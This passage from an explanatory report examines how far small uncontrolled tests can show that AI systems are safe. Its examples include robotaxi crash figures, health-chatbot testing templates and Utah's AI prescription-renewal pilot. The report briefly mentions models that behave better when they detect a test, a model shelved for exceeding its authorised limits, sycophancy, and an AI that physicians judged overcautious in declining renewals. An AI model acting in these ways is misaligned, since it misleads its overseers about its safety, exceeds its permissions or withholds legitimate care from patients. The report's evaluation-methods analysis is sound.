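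The results for individual cities can also look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so they would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. In an earlier release, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there, although they had no reported crashes. The result for head-on crashes in which airbags deployed is similarly uncertain, even across all the cities, because Waymo's cars had nine and average drivers would have been expected to have 13.

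There is even less evidence about freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them but paused those rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The overall figures also combine many versions of the software, so they can't show whether the latest update made the cars better or worse.

Other harms don't appear in crash statistics. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. For example, a car that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without crashing.

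### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" has no standard definition. The table shows how many crashes and deaths average drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, using Waymo's benchmarks for Austin, where Tesla started its service, and the national death rate.

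| Outcome | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1.2 | 29% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 0.9 | 41% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.06 | 94% |
| Death | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Average drivers would therefore quite often cover this distance without a notable incident, even if "notable" included every injury. By the rule of three, Tesla's result is compatible with a rate of up to about eight notable incidents per million miles.

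Critics of Tesla have also drawn strong conclusions from small numbers. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for average drivers. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* used an earlier count of nine crashes in 500,000 miles and a human figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. That human figure appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles would make it about one every 300,000 miles.

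Tesla's 14 crashes also include contacts that few people would report to the police. If 22 per cent met the IIHS standard, as in the IIHS sample of automated vehicles, about three would count, or 3.9 per million miles. That is close to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. But with only three crashes, the true rate could be from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles, and the 22 per cent share may not apply to Tesla.

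A safety monitor who could stop the car was on board for most of those miles, so the rate without one could be higher. Tesla also redacts much of its crash reports, so outsiders can't judge each crash as IIHS did. Tesla first reported that a July 2025 crash caused only property damage, then changed the record in December to show that someone had gone to hospital.

Tesla says that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software it offers to car owners, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, uses federal reports to argue that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. Part of any rise could come from more use off the highway, which grew from 36 to 42 per cent of miles in about a year. Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures the software and an attentive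 driver together, because owners have to watch the road and take over when necessary.

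## How should a small uncontrolled test be designed, reported and used in decisions?

Tesla's "zero notable incidents" would have been stronger evidence if the company had defined "notable" before the cars set off. Defining terms in advance is the easiest way to improve a small test. There are several other remedies, but each fixes only some of the weaknesses, so the right choice depends on the claim testers want to make.

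### Rules fixed before the first session

Testers who choose their indicators after seeing the data can often find one that looks good. If a harmful chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of a clean count on each of ten unrelated indicators, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 40 per cent. Repeating a test and reporting only the best run has a similar effect. A test of 100 sessions has a 37 per cent chance of missing a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of sessions, but the chance that at least one of three such tests misses it is about 75 per cent.

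Testers also need to fix stopping rules in advance, and they can calculate how often a rule would pause a test at a given error rate. Suppose they agree to pause at the second serious error in 100 sessions. They would then pause a system with a 5 per cent serious error rate 96 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 per cent rate 26 per cent of the time. If 26 per cent seems too low, they can pause at the first error and accept more false alarms.

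Setting the rules in advance prevents cherry-picking, but testers can still choose the wrong indicator. None of the tests that OpenAI required before its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, and registering those tests publicly would not have changed that. Testers therefore also need a place to record anything that seems odd, and a named person who has to look into it before release.

### Checking that the test can find a fault

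Testers can estimate how often supervisors catch errors by planting some. Nobody should deliberately give a patient bad advice in a live clinic, but testers can slip doctored transcripts or sessions with actors into a supervisor's normal queue. Ten planted errors give a very rough estimate. If supervisors catch 45 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 80 per cent.

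The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A tenfold overdose is easier to spot than a question the chatbot should have asked but didn't, so it makes sense to report the detection rate separately for each kind of error. Even a perfect rate doesn't rule out injuries that appear only later.

Testers can check the whole procedure by running the same test on a model with a known fault, such as an old version or a copy trained to give poor advice. If the faulty model also passes, the new model's clean result is very little evidence of safety. Kaur calls this a positive control and warns about evaluation awareness. If the new model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the faulty model's result will make the test seem better at detecting faults in the new model than it is.

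### Silent running, randomisation and follow-up

In silent running, the system's output affects nobody, so the test can safely include the emergencies and pregnant patients that a first live test leaves out. It can also cover thousands of real cases cheaply. This enlarges the sample and narrows the gap between test cases and real ones. But silent running can't show how people respond to the advice, and it is less suited to chatbots, which can't hold a conversation with a patient unless the patient sees their output.

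When the silent AI system and the clinician disagree, only the clinician's decision is carried out. For example, if a clinician refuses to renew a drug that the AI would have renewed, nobody finds out how the renewal would have affected the patient.

A randomised comparison can test whether the AI caused a change in outcomes, and it is sometimes easier to arrange than developers suggest. For example, a clinic that can supervise only half of its patients' chats can draw lots to decide which patients get a supervised chat, and a company introducing a tool at 20 clinics can randomise the order in which they receive it. Small randomised tests still miss rare harms, as even the Kenyan trial did with more than 9,000 patients, but they help planners of a larger trial estimate how often the outcome occurs without the AI.

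Following up patients lets testers measure harm directly instead of relying on an indicator. Testers need to decide in advance which events count as harm and how long to follow patients, then search medical records as well as phone them. Suppose they reach 78 of 98 patients and find that none has come to harm. The upper bound on the rate of harm is 3.8 per cent for people like those 78, but the other 20 could be worse off, because serious illness can make patients hard to reach. Without a comparison group, the cause of any harm also remains uncertain.

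Monitoring after release can provide data from many users under real conditions. It works only if someone is actively looking for harm, knows how many people used the system, and has the authority to withdraw it. Monitoring detects harm only after users have been exposed to it, so it is a poor substitute for the earlier steps when the harm is severe or irreversible.

### What DECIDE-AI asks authors to report

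DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early studies of AI in clinics, appeared in 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 sub-items, and ten general ones. It is written for systems that support decisions about patients, and many of its items concern the people using the system as much as the software:

- which patients and users took part, and how the users learned to work with the system
- which version ran, what data it received and how it presented its output
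- where it fitted into care, and who made the final decision
- how often people used it as intended, and how often they agreed with it
- any changes to the system during the study, with the reasons for them
- how the researchers defined and looked for errors and harm, and what they found
- how easy the system was to use, and whether users improved with practice

Several of these items apply to AMIE. The item on changes covers the switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash halfway through the study. The item on harm covers how researchers identified risks to patients. For AMIE, the answer would have been that supervisors watched the chats and nobody systematically checked for harm afterwards.

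DECIDE-AI makes a weak study easier to recognise, but it doesn't set a minimum sample size or pass mark, or require a comparison group. Researchers could follow every item and still conclude too much from 98 patients.

### Kaur's template, filled in

Kaur proposes a template for tests in which a model produced no harmful output, with one form for each model and category of harm. The template's 22 fields concern numbers more than clinical practice. She reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

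The table shows the main fields filled in for an invented test. A developer runs 300 scripted conversations with a health chatbot, five for each of 60 scenarios. Graders find no dangerous answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Chatbot tells a patient who needs same-day care to wait |
| Procedure | Fixed scripts, with no attempt to adapt to the replies |
| Trial unit | One conversation |
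| Trials and harmful events | 300 and 0 |
| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | 0.1, from a run on an older, faulty model |
| Effective sample size | 300 / 1.4 = 214 |
| Exact upper bound | 1.0% |
| Upper bound allowing for clustering | 1.2% |
| Evidence required | Likelihood ratio of 0.05 or less |
| Event rate for the known-bad model | 2% (6 of 300) |
| Event rate for an acceptable model | 0.5% (assumed) |
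| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.010, or 0.023 allowing for clustering |
| Coverage of real use | English only; not compared with real messages |
| Claim supported | Rate below 1.2% in these scripted scenarios |

The required ratio of 0.05 assumes even odds that the chatbot is unsafe and a judgement that releasing an unsafe chatbot would be 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The test appears to meet this requirement comfortably, but the estimate of the faulty model's rate is uncertain because it is based on six events in 300. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 0.22, or 0.28 allowing for clustering, well above the required 0.05.

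The correlation is another weak point. Kaur asks testers to estimate it from the run or give an upper bound, but a run with no harmful events contains no information about how such events cluster. Here the developer took the figure from the older model, whose faults may cluster differently.

The sample size of 300 is just above the 299 that Kaur requires for a less than 5 per cent chance of missing a harm as common as 1 in 100. Clustering raises that chance to about 8 per cent, so the developer shouldn't claim that it is below 5 per cent.

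It would be worth adding a separate field to the template for the graders' detection rate, which a run on a known-bad model only partly reflects. If graders catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors, the bound of 1.2 per cent rises to 1.5 per cent. For harms too rare for any feasible test, Kaur wants developers to admit that a clean result can't establish safety and to state what other evidence they are relying on.

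### Staged release in Utah

A developer can use the upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions from one stage to decide how many people to expose in the next. After 100 clean sessions the bound is about 3 per cent, so another 1,000 sessions could plausibly include 30 harmful ones. If that many would be unacceptable, the next stage should be smaller or keep more supervision.

Utah is trying a staged approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. The system also checks a prescription database. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

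Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that, as a safeguard, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. If they found no errors in a class and had missed none, the error rate for that class would be below about 1.2 per cent.

The terms that the parties signed in October 2025 are weaker. They appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is a signed contract despite its title:

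1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The 250 patients are a total for all drugs, and the agreement's list covers at least nine classes of drug. If the patients were spread evenly, each class would have about 28, and a class with no observed errors could still have an error rate of up to about 10 per cent. The classes also differ greatly in risk. The list includes vitamins, blood thinners and flecainide, one of the two drugs that CAST stopped testing early because of deaths. Flecainide still has legitimate uses, but a safe renewal may depend on whether the patient has had a heart attack since the last prescription.

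Even if the first phase found no wrong renewals, an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the error rate would allow about 12 among the next 1,000 patients, if each had one renewal. Physicians would review those patients' renewals only after they were issued. In the third phase, if Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a 5 per cent sample would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

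The agreement lists several measures of performance, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level the system must reach. Doctronic must report harm to patients "of which [it] becomes aware", which is a much weaker requirement than following up with patients.

### What happened in the first phase

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician approved 97 per cent of the renewal recommendations.

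The second figure is less reassuring than it seems because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have disagreed with the AI in some of the 91 per cent of cases where the first agreed. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the reviewer might not know about it either.

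A request for more information isn't proof of an error, though. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Physicians also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the project, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reported serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate risk at most.

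In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. According to TechTarget, the board argued that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

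The state refused to suspend the pilot. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but it can't justify the second, when patients will no longer have that protection. The reply also says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, but it doesn't define what would count.

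Doctronic's best argument is that waiting for an appointment can also harm patients. In a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2026), the company describes someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks to be seen and risks a stroke by skipping doses. If that happens often, an AI that makes occasional mistakes could still prevent more harm than it causes. The pilot can't show whether it does, because it doesn't randomly assign patients to the AI or to the usual route.

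The state has since made changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to a patient's existing health record, which could reveal facts the patient left out. The State of Utah slides list improved requirements for health records, an outside check of Doctronic's data and the removal of one drug, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed. About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

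Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots that Utah announced in October. One, by Nolla Health, lets AI prescribe creams and gels for acne. HealthDay reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent a month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, but the likely harm is smaller too. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. The other two companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce supervision. Requiring approval is better than a schedule based mainly on patient numbers, provided the regulators know what evidence they would not accept.

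### Combining a small test with earlier evidence

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Agreement in the renewal pilot was lower, at 91 per cent. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the methods of review differ, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a good result on one task will hold for another.

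Conservative Bayesian inference gives earlier evidence some weight while limiting how much it can make a system look safer than it is. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed it for software whose failure could kill people, and later applied it to driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can really justify. In the conservative version, assessors make only one or two statements that they can defend, then use the probabilities that fit those statements and give the least favourable answer.

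Suppose assessors are θ confident that the error rate is no higher than a low value ε, and they want to claim that it is no higher than p. After n clean trials, their confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula assumes the worst case for both good and bad systems. It takes a good system's error rate to be exactly ε, the good rate at which a clean test is least likely, and a bad system's to be just above p, where a clean test is most likely for a bad system.

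For example, take an invented renewal system that makes no errors in 250 independent cases, and let ε be 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 1 in 100 | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 56% |
| 80% | 97% | 84% |

The test greatly strengthens the weaker claim and barely affects the stronger one, which still rests almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

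If the test produces an error, the assessors also have to state the lowest error rate they consider possible, because a single error would refute a belief that the system never fails. For assessors who started at 80 per cent and set this rate at 1 in 10,000, one error in the 250 cases reduces the guaranteed confidence in the 1-in-100 claim from 97 to 32 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian analysis might reduce confidence less, and the conservative method can be too pessimistic to be useful when errors are expected.

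It also can't correct an inflated starting figure. Someone has to justify the 80 per cent, and a developer has an interest in a high number. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2020 that an earlier version's record can be misleading evidence even when the new version is certainly better.

Suppose the old system's error rate was either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, with equal probability. The new version keeps the rate at 1 in 1,000 if it was already that low, and reduces it to 1 in 100 if it was 1 in 10. After 250 cases without an error, someone who assumed the old error rates still applied would be almost certain that the new version's rate is 1 in 1,000. The correct probability is 91 per cent, because 250 cases would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 1 in 10 but could miss one of 1 in 100.

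### When a bad result should count for more

A bad result can justify stopping a release even when a good result from the same test would not justify going ahead. One confirmed failure shows that the system can fail in that way, while an absence of failures may be due to luck, weak graders or an easy test. Delaying a release by mistake is also usually less harmful than going ahead by mistake, since a company can release a delayed model later but can't undo an injury.

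For example, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays a report that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could decide to wait without knowing how often this would happen in public use or whether anyone would be hurt. If the model had passed, the company would still have needed evidence about other failures and about how the model behaves outside a test.

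This policy can delay a release because of a faulty grader or an unrealistic scenario, and delay harms people whom the system would have helped. Testers can reduce this harm by first responding to a bad result with a pause and an investigation, and by agreeing beforehand what would allow the release to resume.

Passing the same test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Developers who adjust a model until it passes may have taught it to handle or recognise those particular scenarios. They need new scenarios that nobody used during the repair. Running the original faulty model on the new scenarios as well shows whether the new test would have caught the problem.
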